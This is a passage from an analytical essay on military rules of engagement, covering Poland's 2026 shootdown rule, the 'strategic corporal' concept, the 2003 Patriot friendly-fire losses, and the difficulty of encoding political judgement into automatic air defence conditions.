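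Tomczyk gave two versions of the evidence required. He told reporters in Dęblin that a pilot or commander would only need to read the radar, and Militarnyi's *Poland to Change Rules for Shooting Down Russian Aircraft* (2026) described the change that way. His written statement, quoted in Interia's *"Strzelanie do obiektów". Wojsko zmienia procedury dla pilotów*, is much stricter. It requires several pieces of information that together give enough certainty:

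- the direction from which the object crossed the border
- the lack of a correct reply to electronic interrogation
- agreement between different radars that they are tracking the same target
- a speed, height and path typical of a cruise missile or drone.

He added that neither silence nor an odd flight path alone could make an object hostile, because transponders fail, radios break and interference can throw off satellite navigation. The written version is presumably the better guide to the rule, but a government that wanted only to deter might be tempted to leave the loose version uncorrected because it is more frightening.

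Both versions cover all foreign aircraft, with or without crews. But the last item in the list describes missiles and drones, and according to Notes from Poland's *Poland changes rules of engagement for firing on foreign aircraft* (2026), Tomczyk named fast jet drones and cruise missiles as the main reason for the change. The announcement does not remove the stricter legal limits on shooting at crewed aircraft, and it does not suggest that Polish pilots should treat a stray Russian helicopter like a missile.

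By 25 November Tomczyk was saying the change had already taken effect. In TVN24's *Strefa zakazu lotów na wschodzie Polski*, he said the change also required a permanent no-fly zone along the eastern border, up to some tens of kilometres deep, which he expected to begin in late December or early January. An object that entered the zone from Ukraine at a certain height and speed, and showed on radar, would be a legitimate target. The zone should reduce mistaken shots by keeping harmless aircraft out of the area where pilots expect missiles, which Iran failed to do around Tehran in January 2020. It would also give the rule a clearer boundary.

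### NATO's plan and the missiles of 20 November

NATO has been changing its own arrangements at the same time. Since 1961 it had relied on air policing, in which fighters take off to identify and intercept intruders. Thomas told the news site Rapporteur that NATO's supreme commander decided in autumn 2025, after the drones entered Poland, to move to full air defence. Interfax's *В НАТО перешли от патрулирования воздушного пространства к полноценной ПВО* relays his account that the alliance put previously separate missions under one command and unified the rules for using force. In March 2026 the supreme commander, General Alexus Grynkewich, confirmed to the US Senate that NATO was rewriting its standing plan, which Centrum.cz calls Standing Defense Plan 12000. *Top U.S. Air Force Officer In Europe Implementing New NATO Air Defense* (Altman, 2026) reports that the alliance was putting the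 plan into effect by September.

The new arrangements faced a hard test on 20 November. Russian missiles fell in south-eastern Poland during an exercise for a possible postwar mission in Ukraine, and Tusk thought this was probably a deliberate provocation, as PBS News' *NATO calls Russian missiles landing in Poland a 'grave violation' of airspace* (2026) reported. Early reports described two missiles and a suspected drone. Investigators later identified all three as Kh-101s, according to UA.News' *An “Air Shield” for Warsaw* (2026).

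Rzeczpospolita's *Szwedzki Gripen ścigał rosyjski pocisk nad Polską. Generał ujawnia, dlaczego nie strzelił* explains why a Swedish Gripen pilot did not shoot at a suspected Russian missile over Poland. He was flying one of two Gripens under NATO's air operations centre at Uedem in Germany, which had issued a "condition based order" that let the pilots decide for themselves to shoot once certain conditions were met. The pilot reported that he was probably following a Kh-101. He had permission to fire but held back because, in very bad weather, he could not identify it by eye or with his aircraft's optical sensors.

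The obstacle was therefore identification, not the political leaders or a slow chain of command. General Ireneusz Nowak, Poland's operational commander, said the objects were flying at over 800 km/h but their type was hard to tell on radar. In Minval Politika's *В Польше объяснили, почему не сбивали российские ракеты и дроны*, he says they could have been either cruise missiles or jet drones. Poland would presumably have wanted to shoot down either. It is unclear whether the Polish rule would have let the Gripen pilot fire, or whether it applied to a Swedish aircraft under NATO command at all. But two months after Poland announced that pilots no longer had to see their targets, three missiles crossed the border and no one shot at them.

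### Can the rule deter a missile?

A rule of this kind works mainly as protection. Russia loses a Kh-101 or a one-way drone as soon as it launches it, whatever Poland does, so C is close to zero and the threshold G/(G + C) is close to 1. Even a very likely shootdown therefore gives Russia little reason to hold back. Shooting can still save people on the ground, and it can reduce G if Russia's aim is to hit something or to embarrass NATO. The threat is a strong deterrent only against crewed aircraft, which NATO governments have the most reason not to shoot down.

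Protection is a good enough reason to change the rules, though, and the best argument for changing them is the lack of time. A Kh-101 flies about 15 kilometres a minute, and one of the missiles in November spent roughly three minutes over Poland. In March 2024 another spent 39 seconds there. Requiring a pilot to catch up and look at the target, perhaps at night or in cloud, uses up much of that time. Delegation also makes probing riskier for the intruder. Poland's operational command described the Mi-8's flight as a test of its readiness. A probe that short can end before a pilot who has to ask for permission gets an answer, but a pilot who already has permission may be able to fire in time.

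Poland's rule is closer to what Schelling called "the threat that leaves something to chance" than to a fully automatic commitment. In such a threat, the threatener lets a situation develop that he may not fully control, without promising to act. Poland's rule permits pilots to fire but does not oblige them to, so Russia cannot be sure what a given pilot will do. That uncertainty may deter a crewed intruder with fewer political drawbacks than a promise to shoot. It also worries critics of such rules, because Warsaw cannot be sure what the pilot will do either.

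Tomasz Drewniak, a retired general who once headed the Polish air force inspectorate, objects to shooting down everything that crosses the border, and compares the idea to *Star Wars* in an interview by Miedziński, *Zestrzelenia nad Polską to nie „Gwiezdne Wojny”*. After a target is identified, preparing a shot takes from several seconds to more than ten, and the radar can lose a low target in that time. NATO's eastern flank also lacks long-range radars that can detect low-flying threats, Justin Bronk of RUSI told Politico, according to Gândul's *NATO ezită să trimită noi sisteme de apărare aeriană în România*. If a government announces that nothing will get through, every missile that does makes its next announcement less believable.

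Publishing the indicators also shows an adversary what to imitate. Russia already uses decoys, and faking a track that appears consistently on several radars would be difficult but perhaps not impossible. It would be simpler to jam satellite navigation until a civilian aircraft strayed into the no-fly zone. This is a possible risk, but none of the incidents in the table involved a false track. A more ordinary problem is objects that Russia does not control. The missile that killed two people in the Polish village of Przewodów in November 2022 came from Ukraine's air defences, which were responding to a Russian attack. Poland could have had good reason to shoot it down, but no warning to Moscow could have prevented it from crossing the border.

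Public threats against crewed aircraft also create a problem for the leaders who make them. If a Russian fighter enters Poland and does not leave, Tusk and Sikorski will have to either shoot it down and accept a crisis like Turkey's or explain why they did not mean what they said. Russia could exploit this by sending an aircraft whose loss would help it portray NATO as the aggressor, or by making a crossing so short that no sensible commander would fire on it. Rutte's case-by-case formula avoids this problem but is a weaker deterrent.

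After the missiles of 20 November, Poland asked its allies to consider firing earlier, at missiles still over Ukraine but heading for NATO territory. UNN's *Rutte* (2026), citing Bloomberg, notes that this would extend NATO's defence into a combat zone and that Rutte has urged allies to avoid steps towards direct confrontation with Russia. Firing earlier would also make the rule less clear. Drewniak says that in one recent attack more than ten missiles and drones flew towards Poland, and most turned sharply just before the border to strike the Lviv area from the west. A pilot firing early would have destroyed weapons that were never going to enter Poland, and Russia could not have known in advance which flight paths NATO would fire on.

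Rutte said on 1 December that the allies had no consensus on the proposal, though Grynkewich had sent a radar surveillance aircraft forward (Anews, *NATO chief says no consensus on shooting down Russian drones, missiles*, 2026). The foreign ministers met the next day and still did not agree (Stan, *„Fără consens”. Rutte recunoaște eșecul țărilor NATO în privința solicitării majore formulate*, 2026). For now, NATO pilots must wait until a missile crosses the border, and then have perhaps three minutes to act.

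## The strategic corporal, and whether a machine can be one

A pilot with three minutes to deal with a missile is a fairly junior officer whose mistake could cause a crisis for his government. Soldiers call someone in this position a "strategic corporal", a term from a 1999 piece by General Charles Krulak, then head of the US Marine Corps. Scholars now also use the term in arguments about military AI. Whether it fits a weapon that follows pre-set rules depends on what Krulak expected to keep his corporal from doing harm.

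### Corporal Hernandez holds his fire

Krulak (1999) made his case in *The Strategic Corporal* with an invented story. Corporal Hernandez leads a squad of Marines in the capital of a starving Central African country, where his platoon guards a food distribution point that serves over 5,000 people a day. One morning his lieutenant sends the squad to man a roadblock as two rival warlords, Nedeed and Mubasa, close in on the area with their gunmen. At 9:31 an aid organisation's helicopter crashes nearby, apparently shot down, and Nedeed's men run towards the wreck, where at least two people have survived. Four minutes later, three vehicles full of Mubasa's men, waving automatic weapons and grenade launchers, push through the crowd to the roadblock, with a television crew close behind. People in the crowd throw rocks, cutting a Marine's face, and then throw a petrol bomb.

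Under the squad's rules of engagement, anyone seen with an automatic weapon or deliberately threatening a Marine counts as hostile. The Marines' commander had explained this policy to the warlords weeks before. Hernandez could therefore order his squad to fire on Mubasa's men, but he doesn't. He knows that reinforcements are minutes away, that the helicopter came down in a neighbouring force's sector, and that a gunfight would probably kill civilians and endanger the aid mission. He also doesn't know what either warlord intends. So he radios the neighbouring force, which has sent medics to the crash without realising that Nedeed's men are heading there too. The force reinforces its checkpoints. Hernandez's lieutenant arrives with a second squad and a local mediator, who calms the crowd through a bullhorn, and the gunmen withdraw.

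Krulak expected such mornings to become common. In what he called the "three block war", Marines might hand out food, keep two factions apart and fight a battle, all within a few hours and three city blocks. A young Marine far from any senior officer, and probably on camera, would be the most visible sign of American foreign policy, so his decisions could affect the whole operation and the country's standing. Krulak concluded that the Marine Corps should trust its corporals more. He wanted it to form their character from recruit training onwards, keep educating them, and replace micromanagement with latitude, including the "freedom to fail", while holding them strictly accountable.

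The rule Hernandez worked under allowed him to shoot certain people but did not require him to. If an autonomous weapon had been given the same rule as its conditions for firing, it would have followed the rule exactly by opening fire at 9:35 into a crowd that included women and children, with a film crew watching.

The story is better as an illustration than as evidence, because Krulak also chose its ending. If Mubasa's men had started shooting, Hernandez would have been responsible for failing to fire, like the lieutenant on USS *Stark*.

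### How the corporal became a warning

Krulak meant to encourage officers to delegate, but many readers took the opposite lesson. *Debunking the Myth of the Strategic Corporal* (Feltey, 2015) traced the change through military manuals. The US Joint Chiefs of Staff had already warned in 1995 that inappropriate actions by junior leaders could have harmful political effects. A 2004 British manual on peace operations gave the example of a corporal whose words or actions reach the media and force ministers to respond. It predicted that political and military leaders would therefore want to direct the lowest tactical actions themselves. American and British counterinsurgency manuals of 2006 and 2010 were more balanced. They said that a corporal's decisions could have strategic consequences "both good and bad", and told commanders to trust their subordinates. But by 2007 a writer whom Feltey quotes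 had noticed that Marines seemed to use the term only when warning leaders about the press.

*The Strategic Corporal Revisited* (Lovell and Baker, 2017) includes both meanings of the term. Its foreword quotes a 2009 Marine Corps definition of a strategic corporal as someone who is "morally and ethically adept", knows the local language and culture, and has the trust of the people above and below him. In the introduction, Lovell stresses that soldiers' decisions far from their senior officers can have disastrous strategic and political consequences.

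Feltey, a US Army officer, considers the warning both false and harmful. He studied the My Lai massacre in Vietnam, the abuse of prisoners at Abu Ghraib in Iraq, a rape and murder case involving American soldiers in Iraq, and the Panjwai massacre in Afghanistan. He concluded that errors of policy, not tactical incidents alone, change the outcome of a conflict. Meanwhile, fear of such incidents had led senior officers to take decisions away from their subordinates. Franklin Annis, a National Guard officer writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, agrees about the harm but thinks Abu Ghraib had a significant strategic effect. He adds that the soldiers responsible had not received the preparation Krulak recommended. So he would keep the term and teach officers its original meaning.

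### The tactical general

Better communications made it easy for senior officers to take over. *Tactical Generals* (Singer, 2009) describes a four-star general who watched live video from a Predator drone for two hours. The general satisfied himself that a compound was a legitimate target, ordered the strike and even chose the size of the bomb. Singer calls such an officer a "tactical general", the opposite of Krulak's corporal.

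The general had good reasons to do a junior officer's work. He knew his own intentions better than any subordinate could, and he would have had to answer for any civilian deaths. But his own work went undone in the meantime. An Air Force officer told Singer about information that could have saved lives but sat in somebody's email queue for six hours. A former Predator squadron commander worried that lieutenants would grow up believing that the people at headquarters know better, and would later become generals without having made such decisions themselves.

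Distant commanders can also misread what they see. In 2002, during Operation Anaconda in Afghanistan, American commanders watched live video of al-Qaeda fighters crossing a mountain and took them for Americans, because the plan had put Americans there. Their mistake is harder to excuse than that of Admiral Less, who approved the shot at Iran Air 655 without being able to see the ship's data.

A paper from the Institute for National Strategic Studies, part of the US National Defense University, argues that this worry about micromanagement is exaggerated, and that it has distanced presidents from the operations they start and made senior officers reluctant to impose successful tactics on brigades in Iraq and Afghanistan. The point about presidents applies especially to a shot that could start a crisis with another state, because managing such a crisis is a political leader's job.

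A serious war might end the tactical general anyway. According to CEPA, an American think tank, command posts give away their positions mainly through radio and network traffic, so commanders who direct every action by video link are likely to die. Colonel Mark Boone, writing in the Marine Corps Gazette (2021), complains that colonels now make decisions that belong to captains. He expects poor communications in future wars to force those decisions back down, and wants the Marines to revive the strategic corporal.

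### Whether the pilot and the missile operator fit

The F-16 pilot who shot down the Su-24 resembles Krulak's Corporal Hernandez in that the pilot's missile set off a crisis between states. But Hernandez also had discretion and knowledge of the scene, and the pilot may have had little of either.

How much discretion the pilot had depends on which Turkish account is true. In the government's first version, he had none. In Colonel Durmuş's version, General Ünal acted as a tactical general and the pilot carried out his order. By that account, the air force left decisions about Russian aircraft to an experienced commander, whereas Krulak would have trained the corporal to weigh the country's interests himself. Only Şimşek's version, which has the least support, gives the pilot real discretion, and in it he is the blundering subordinate described in the later manuals.

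The pilot also knew much less than Hernandez. Most of what Hernandez needed to know about the crowd, the gunmen and the neighbouring troops was in front of him or a radio call away. The pilot had a distant radar contact and a line on a map. He could not have seen from the cockpit how Russia would react, because the relevant facts were in Moscow and Ankara. Krulak's argument for trusting the person on the spot works best when that person can observe the facts that matter strategically. In a border shootdown, that person may be badly placed to judge whether shooting down the aircraft is worth a crisis, even if he is best placed to identify it.

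The missile operator near Tehran in January 2020 fits the idea of the strategic corporal even less well. By Hajizadeh's account, he had ten seconds to decide. He had the power to fire but almost none of the knowledge that might have justified trusting him with it. Staff at the airport could have told him that an airliner had just taken off.

The Swedish Gripen pilot who followed a missile over Poland is a better match. Like Hernandez, he had permission to fire and chose not to, though it is less clear that he was right.

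### From the corporal to the machine

Krulak's idea suggests an argument about weapons that act on pre-set rules. It runs as follows:

1. A tactical act can have strategic effects.
2. Krulak's safeguard against bad effects is judgement on the spot.
3. A system acting on pre-set rules weighs only what its rules include.
4. So whoever writes and activates the rule must make the strategic judgement beforehand.

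Feltey's case studies challenge the claim that a tactical act can have strategic effects, but he asked whether a crime had changed the outcome of a war already under way. It takes much less to damage relations between two states at peace, as Turkey and Russia found. The shootdown was not the only cause, since Putin chose the sanctions and the two governments were already backing opposite sides in Syria. But the argument requires only that one shot can set such events going.

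Most shootdowns do not become international crises. Turkey had earlier shot down a Syrian helicopter and a Syrian fighter without a comparable crisis. The main differences were whose aircraft it was and how that state chose to respond. A rule that describes only position, height and speed covers neither. Feltey's view that the decisive errors are policy errors even supports the argument's conclusion, since writing an engagement rule makes policy.

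### Ten seconds of judgement

Krulak relied on judgement on the spot, but not on that alone. Hernandez keeps his lieutenant informed all morning, and the commander's talks with the warlords have so far protected the Marines from attack. Hernandez's character and training date from years earlier, so people had prepared part of the safeguard in advance, much as engineers prepare a machine. The difference is that his training equipped him for a situation nobody had described to him.

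The harder objection is that a human with ten seconds also only applies a rule. He sees a fast contact heading for the city, remembers the rule for fast contacts, and follows it or doesn't. If that is all he can do, replacing him with a machine loses little judgement. This seems right for the shortest engagements. It would be unfair to compare a machine at Tehran with Hernandez when the alternative was a frightened man with a misaligned launcher.

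People do sometimes refuse to believe a warning. *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* (Johnson, 2022) gives the example of Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who in 1983 rejected an automated warning of a missile attack. The system had mistaken light reflected off clouds for a missile. But Petrov had minutes to decide, and so did Captain Rogers of the *Vincennes*, who let the supposed F-14 come 10 miles closer after he had permission to fire. How much is lost by removing the person therefore depends on how long he would have had to decide.

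A machine may also have advantages over a person under stress. It feels no fear, and if nobody is aboard, it need not protect itself. L, the loss from sparing an attacker, is then small. If L falls from the captain's 100 to 1 while the loss from a wrong shot stays at 10, the firing threshold rises from 0.09 to 10/(10 + 1), or about 0.91, so the machine can wait for much better evidence. This would help a drone on patrol. It matters much less for a system that defends a warship or a city, where L consists mostly of other people's lives.

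Machines would avoid some errors of perception too. A weapon that took the altitude directly from the data aboard *Vincennes* would not have mistaken a climb for a descent. But if Admiral Crowe was right that the false reports made little difference, a machine that tracked the airliner accurately but had the same presumption of hostility in its rules would also have shot it down.

### What a rule can include

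The rules of a pre-set system can include political considerations, so the claim that it takes into account only what its rules include is weaker than it may sound. Programmers could write Turkey's alleged distinction between Syrian and Russian aircraft into an air defence system, if the system could tell the two apart. They could also add a rule against firing during peace talks.

The difficulty in writing such a rule is anticipating every circumstance that matters. To reproduce what Hernandez did, the rule would have to treat men with automatic weapons as hostile, except when civilians are standing around them, unless the men start shooting, with further exceptions for the reinforcements, the neighbouring force and the mediator. Each exception is easy to write after reading Krulak's story. But ten yes-or-no circumstances give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations, and whoever writes the rule has to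 decide, explicitly or by default, what the weapon does in every one.

Johnson's theory of what is missing builds on the "OODA loop" of John Boyd, an American fighter pilot and military theorist, who described decision-making as a cycle of observing, orienting, deciding and acting. Armies like the loop because it seems to reward speed, but Johnson thinks orientation matters more. At this stage, people interpret what they observe in light of their culture, experience and recent events. He argues that algorithms cut off from that context may detect patterns very well and still misunderstand a new situation. People can reason towards the best explanation of something they have never seen before, and can notice that their own approach is failing.

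More capable AI might weaken this point. Johnson wrote about narrow systems built for particular tasks, but general-purpose models can now process news reports and diplomatic messages that no fixed rule could anticipate. Such a model might be able to weigh political context. A weapon connected to it would have something like a corporal's discretion, and the argument about pre-set rules would no longer apply directly.

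But a government would still have to decide whether to trust it with that discretion. If Durmuş was telling the truth, Turkey did not trust even its own pilots and controllers to decide about Russian aircraft, although they could follow the news. Krulak also made his corporals strictly accountable for what they did, and a model cannot be demoted or stand trial. Johnson himself is pessimistic about more general systems, which he imagines could run the whole loop without people, make corporals and generals obsolete, and give little weight to the moral limits on war. He presents this as speculation, and it depends heavily on what goals such systems would have.

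### When "beforehand" is

The conclusion that someone must make the strategic judgement beforehand also rests on the assumption that nobody can intervene once the system is running. Under command by negation, an officer would still have the authority to stop the shot, but he could use it only if he had time to understand what was happening.

"Beforehand" can also mean anything from years to minutes before the shot. A minister may approve the rule years in advance, when he can only guess at the state of relations on the day. The officer who activates the weapon that morning may know that an ambassador has just protested, or that another country's bombers have begun to use the area. Minutes before the shot, an operator could even mark one identified aircraft on the screen and give the system a conditional order to fire if that aircraft crosses the border. The operator or his superior would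 have made the strategic judgement, and the machine would only have to determine whether the aircraft had crossed.

So the pre-set rule pushes the judgement far into the past only when the people who activate the system treat the rule as if it had already settled the political question, while the people who wrote it assumed that somebody would consider that question on the day. Each group could then reasonably believe that the other had made the judgement.

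### Keeping AI to tactical tasks

Johnson argues that confining AI to tactical tasks and leaving strategy to people will do little to contain the strategic effects. He writes that tactical decisions "are not made in a vacuum" and always have strategic effects. "Always" is too strong, as the Syrian helicopter suggests. But his argument still holds if some tactical decisions have strategic effects and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones will. Shooting down an intruder over a border looks like a purely tactical task, in which only speed and accuracy matter, but it can have strategic effects if the intruder turns out to be Russian.

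Johnson's other reason is that he expects the division of labour between people and machines to blur. In principle, the machine predicts what a contact is and the officer judges what to do about it. But people tend to defer to automated advice when they are busy or under stress, which psychologists call automation bias, and the software also determines which data they see. Rivalry with other armed forces adds pressure to decide faster. As a result, an officer who formally makes every decision may in practice be confirming the machine's.

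Johnson thinks that AI could strengthen both Krulak's corporals and Singer's generals. Junior leaders would have more powerful tools, but they would also have to judge how far to trust a prediction, whether acting on it would be ethical, and when the system needed adjusting because the situation had changed. He doubts that training could prepare many people for this. Under pressure, some might alter the software without permission or act against their political leaders' aims. If an enemy jammed their communications, they would have to act without guidance from their superiors.

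Generals would meanwhile receive better live information and be more tempted to intervene. Junior officers would then get less practice at deciding and less chance to question an order that made no sense on the ground. Johnson leaves open whether the two trends would complement each other or conflict.

Johnson draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow's work on accidents to explain why a collision would be dangerous. In a complex system, failures are hard to foresee, so the people nearest to them need freedom to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, where one step follows another with no slack, responding quickly requires central control. A system that is both seems to need improvising corporals and controlling generals at once. Networked air defence is plausibly such a system, though Johnson's case is mostly theoretical and he does not measure how often such failures occur. His worry about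 automation bias has better support, since he cites experiments in which people deferred to machines.

### Who went to war?

Even a machine with excellent judgement might lack the right to start a fight. In the just war tradition, one condition for starting a war is that a proper authority, usually a state that represents its citizens, decides to fight. *The Automation of Authority* (Phillips, 2021) argues that an autonomous weapon acting without supervision cannot meet this condition.

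Phillips imagines the best possible case. A state deploys a system in peacetime that watches for threats from armed groups abroad. The system detects a real and imminent attack that diplomacy cannot prevent. It strikes before the government has time to respond, kills or captures the right people and keeps civilian casualties to a minimum. He asks, "Who went to war here?" The government did not know about the operation until it was under way, so it is hard to say that the state decided to fight.

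The natural reply is that the state authorised the system in advance. A state can be legally responsible for a conflict it did not foresee. Phillips offers two answers. The first is aimed at philosophers such as Duncan MacIntosh, who want autonomous weapons to enforce the law impartially. Phillips says such weapons would be fighting in the name of justice, not to carry out any nation's political will. This answer does not apply to a rule like Turkey's, which plainly expressed the government's will.

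Phillips's other answer is more troublesome. Following the philosopher Yitzhak Benbaji, he holds that the people in whose name a war is fought must be able to veto it, because their objection is a sign that the cause may be unjust. They cannot veto it once an unsupervised system has started to act. Holding the state legally responsible afterwards doesn't restore the veto, since a state can be answerable for a war that nobody with the authority to start one chose.

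Phillips does not conclude that states must ban such weapons. He takes seriously the possibility that proper authority matters less than it seems, since properly authorised wars can also be unjust, and remarks that a competent machine would hardly have started the Iraq War. He also limits his argument to conflicts with armed groups and to systems that people deploy before any fighting has begun. Once a war is under way, people have already decided to fight, so the question of who may start it no longer arises.

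Like the case that worries Phillips, an air defence battery on a peaceful border is switched on before any hostilities. But a single shootdown rarely begins a war, and a state may defend itself against an attack without debating it first. His argument therefore applies most clearly to a system that could start a sustained exchange of fire, for example by striking the airfield an intruder came from.

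Another problem with Phillips's veto argument is that it applies to pilots as well as machines. A minister who gives pilots standing permission to fire cannot stop a shot he learns of only after the missile has left. If that is a defect of authority, it has existed for as long as states have pre-delegated the use of force. Supervision would restore the veto in both cases. Without supervision, the pilot's one advantage is that he can decline to fire when the rule would let him.

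## Air defence systems that fire on pre-set rules

A Patriot missile battery in automatic mode fires at any radar track that meets pre-set conditions unless someone intervenes. The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's Aegis, a radar and missile system for warships, have both had such modes since the 1980s, so armed forces have decades of experience with weapons that act on pre-set rules.

### From radar track to launch

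A pre-set engagement rule works in four steps:

1. Tracking. The radar detects an object several times, and the software joins the detections into a track with a position, height, speed and heading.
2. Classification. The software compares the track with stored profiles and labels it, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. It also interrogates the object electronically, and a correct reply marks it as friendly.
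3. Comparison. The software checks the label and the track against conditions that people entered beforehand, such as "no friendly reply, heading for the ship, within 20 miles".
4. Recommendation or launch. If every condition is true, the system either recommends a shot and waits for an operator to approve it, or launches by itself.

An air defence system that launches by itself under supervision works like command by negation, in that it fires unless the supervisor stops it. Without a supervisor, the pre-set conditions amount to standing permission to fire, and the system fires whenever they are met.

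*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, classes a weapon as semi-autonomous if a person chooses the target before activating it, and as autonomous if the weapon chooses the target after a person activates it. In their automatic modes, Aegis and Patriot are autonomous weapons under human supervision. Their designers added these modes for raids too large for human operators to handle. Crews can quickly take back control, which matters most when friendly aircraft are nearby.

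Aegis also has settings in between, which Paul Scharre of CNAS describes in *Army of None* (2018). The ship's officers write "doctrine statements", which are conditions for particular kinds of threat, and choose how much of the firing sequence to automate for each. In the most automatic setting, the ship fires at whatever matches the statement, though the crew must first enable firing and can disable it. A captain can therefore automate the defence against low-flying missiles and still decide personally about aircraft.

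Many warships also carry a rapid-firing gun for the last few seconds of an attack. The American one is Phalanx, which the crew of USS *Stark* left on standby in 1987. A missile flying at the speed of sound covers two kilometres in about six seconds, so Phalanx can search, track and fire by itself. It selects targets by their speed and course, without checking whether they are friendly. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS *Missouri* released chaff, a cloud of metallic strips, to decoy an Iraqi missile. A Phalanx in automatic mode on the frigate USS *Jarrett* locked on to the chaff and fired. According to a later Pentagon account of friendly-fire incidents, four rounds hit *Missouri*, but nobody was hurt.

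### The Patriot losses of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two aircraft from their own side, a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing all three airmen aboard.

The Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait on 23 March. According to the British Ministry of Defence's 2004 accident report, a Patriot crew was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when the screen showed the symbol for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at the battery. The system interrogated the track and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for a hostile missile. The crew had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence.

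The British investigators found problems at almost every step. The system's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, not just those Iraq might have. The Tornado's transponder had probably failed. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could not easily check the wider air picture. Their training had taught them to react quickly and trust the system, but not to recognise false alarms. If they had waited, the Tornado would have changed course and the system would probably have reclassified it.

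On 2 April the system labelled an F/A-18 over Iraq as a ballistic missile, and two Patriot missiles hit it. This time, by Scharre's account in *Army of None*, nobody gave an order to fire. Units had kept their launchers on standby since the loss of the Tornado. When the supposed missile appeared, an officer ordered the launchers made ready as a precaution. But the system was in automatic mode and all its other conditions for firing were already met, so it fired as soon as the launchers were ready.

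CNAS (2017) attributes the two losses to a "complex mix of human and machine failures". John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, was more critical of the Army than of the crews. He argued in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Army had automated most of the work without preparing people to supervise the machine and notice its rare mistakes. People are bad at this because a crew that has watched the system label hundreds of tracks correctly has little reason to doubt the next label and little practice at checking it. The crew's power to veto a shot is therefore a much weaker safeguard than it appears.

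The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reported in 2005 that Patriot had engaged all nine of the Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened the places it was defending. On that count, two of the eleven objects Patriot shot down or tried to shoot down were friendly aircraft. But the coalition had flown about 41,000 sorties near some 60 Patriot units. If every unit had tracked every sortie, that would be

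41,000 × 60 ≈ 2.5 million

chances to mislabel a friendly aircraft. Even at one error in a million, the expected number of errors would be 2.5. So a system can be right about nearly everything it tracks and still be wrong about a good part of what it fires at, because real attackers are so rare.

Britain and the United States were fighting on the same side, so the losses caused grief and inquiries but no crisis between the two governments. The cases cannot show how a hostile state would react to such a shot. In both, a wrong label led to a launch under human supervision, once because the crew approved it and once because an officer unknowingly removed the last obstacle to it.

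They also differ from the Turkish case in where the fault lay. The Patriot crews were following a reasonable rule, to destroy any missile about to hit them, but their targets were aircraft mislabelled as missiles. If Turkey's account is true, its controllers knew exactly where the Su-24 was and had warned it ten times. Better sensors would have saved the Tornado, but would have saved the Su-24 only if they had also revealed whose aircraft it was and somebody had written a rule that took this into account.

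### Turkey's rule as machine conditions

Suppose Turkey had programmed an automatic missile battery on the border with its rule of October 2015. The battery would launch if all five conditions below were true. The table applies them to the track Turkey published.

| Condition | What happened on 24 November | True from |
|---|---|---|
| Military, with no friendly reply | No correct reply to electronic interrogation, and no civil transponder code (assumed) | About 9:19 |
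| Approached from Syria | The track started over Syria | About 9:19 |
| Warned | Controllers transmitted ten warnings in five minutes | By 9:24 |
| No answer and no turn away | The crew neither replied nor turned | By 9:24 |
| Inside the border | The aircraft crossed at 19,000 feet | 9:24:05 |

The fifth condition is met at 9:24:05, and the battery launches at once. If its missile averages a kilometre a second and the battery is as far from the Su-24 as analysts think the F-16 was, 14 to 19 kilometres, the missile arrives between 9:24:19 and 9:24:24. The Su-24 left Turkey at 9:24:22. A missile fired from 14 kilometres away hits it over Turkey with three seconds to spare, but one fired from 19 kilometres away arrives two seconds too late, and Turkey shoots down a Russian bomber about 260 metres inside Syria even though the battery followed its rule exactly.

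A programmer could fix this by changing the fifth condition to "will be inside the border when the missile arrives". But to hit the Su-24 halfway through its 17-second crossing from 19 kilometres away, the battery would have to launch 10.5 seconds before the aircraft reached the border. The aircraft would then be 1.35 kilometres inside Syria, would not yet have violated Turkish airspace and could still turn away. The F-16 pilot may have faced the same problem, but he could have dealt with it using his judgement in the moment, whereas the programmer has to decide in advance whether Turkey will fire on an aircraft that is still over Syria.

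The battery would also have fired at the other Su-24. By Turkey's account, both aircraft crossed the border after the same warnings, but the F-16 shot down only the second. Adding "unless it is leaving" to the rule would have spared both, because an aircraft flying straight across a narrow strip of land is leaving from the moment it enters. The exception would also spare an aircraft that dropped a bomb on its way across.

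None of the five conditions covers any of the following:

- Nationality. The battery would treat a Russian Su-24 exactly like a Syrian one.
- How brief the crossing would be. The software could have calculated from the track that the aircraft would be gone in 17 seconds, but nothing in the rule uses that figure.
- Whether the crew heard the warnings. The third condition becomes true when controllers transmit, even if the Su-24's radio could not receive the channel.
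- Relations with Moscow. The sensors had no information about the diplomatic protests in October, the gas contracts or the Russian air base an hour's drive from the border.

The length of the crossing is the easiest of these to add. A rule to fire only if the intruder stays for at least 30 seconds would have saved the Su-24. But a cruise missile flies about 7.5 kilometres into the country in that time, so the battery would need a separate rule for missiles and a reliable way to tell them from aircraft.

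### If Russian, ask

Colonel Durmuş testified that only the air force commander could approve a shot at a Russian aircraft. A programmer could try to copy this by adding "if Russian, ask" to the machine's rule. The software would then have to classify each aircraft as "Russian", "not Russian" or "unknown". Turkey said it learned the aircraft's nationality only after shooting it down, and Syria also flew Su-24s. If Turkey's account is true, the software would have classified the aircraft on 24 November as "unknown", and its response would have depended on what the programmer had told it to do with unknown aircraft.

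| How the system treats "unknown" | A silent Syrian aircraft | A silent Russian aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Like "not Russian" | Fires at once | Fires at once, without asking |
| Like "Russian" | Asks first, perhaps too late | Asks first |

The new exception in the first row would protect a Russian aircraft that identified itself, but not the one that flew into Hatay. The rule in the second row would protect that aircraft, but would give up the quick response to Syrian aircraft that was the original reason for delegating, because any Syrian pilot could delay the response by staying silent.

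The second row also requires a rule for what the battery should do if it queries headquarters and nobody answers. If it fires, the exception only delays the shot. If it holds fire, anyone who jams its link to headquarters can disable the battery. The programmer who sets this default might consider it a technical detail, but it determines whether Turkey shoots down Russian aircraft when its communications fail.

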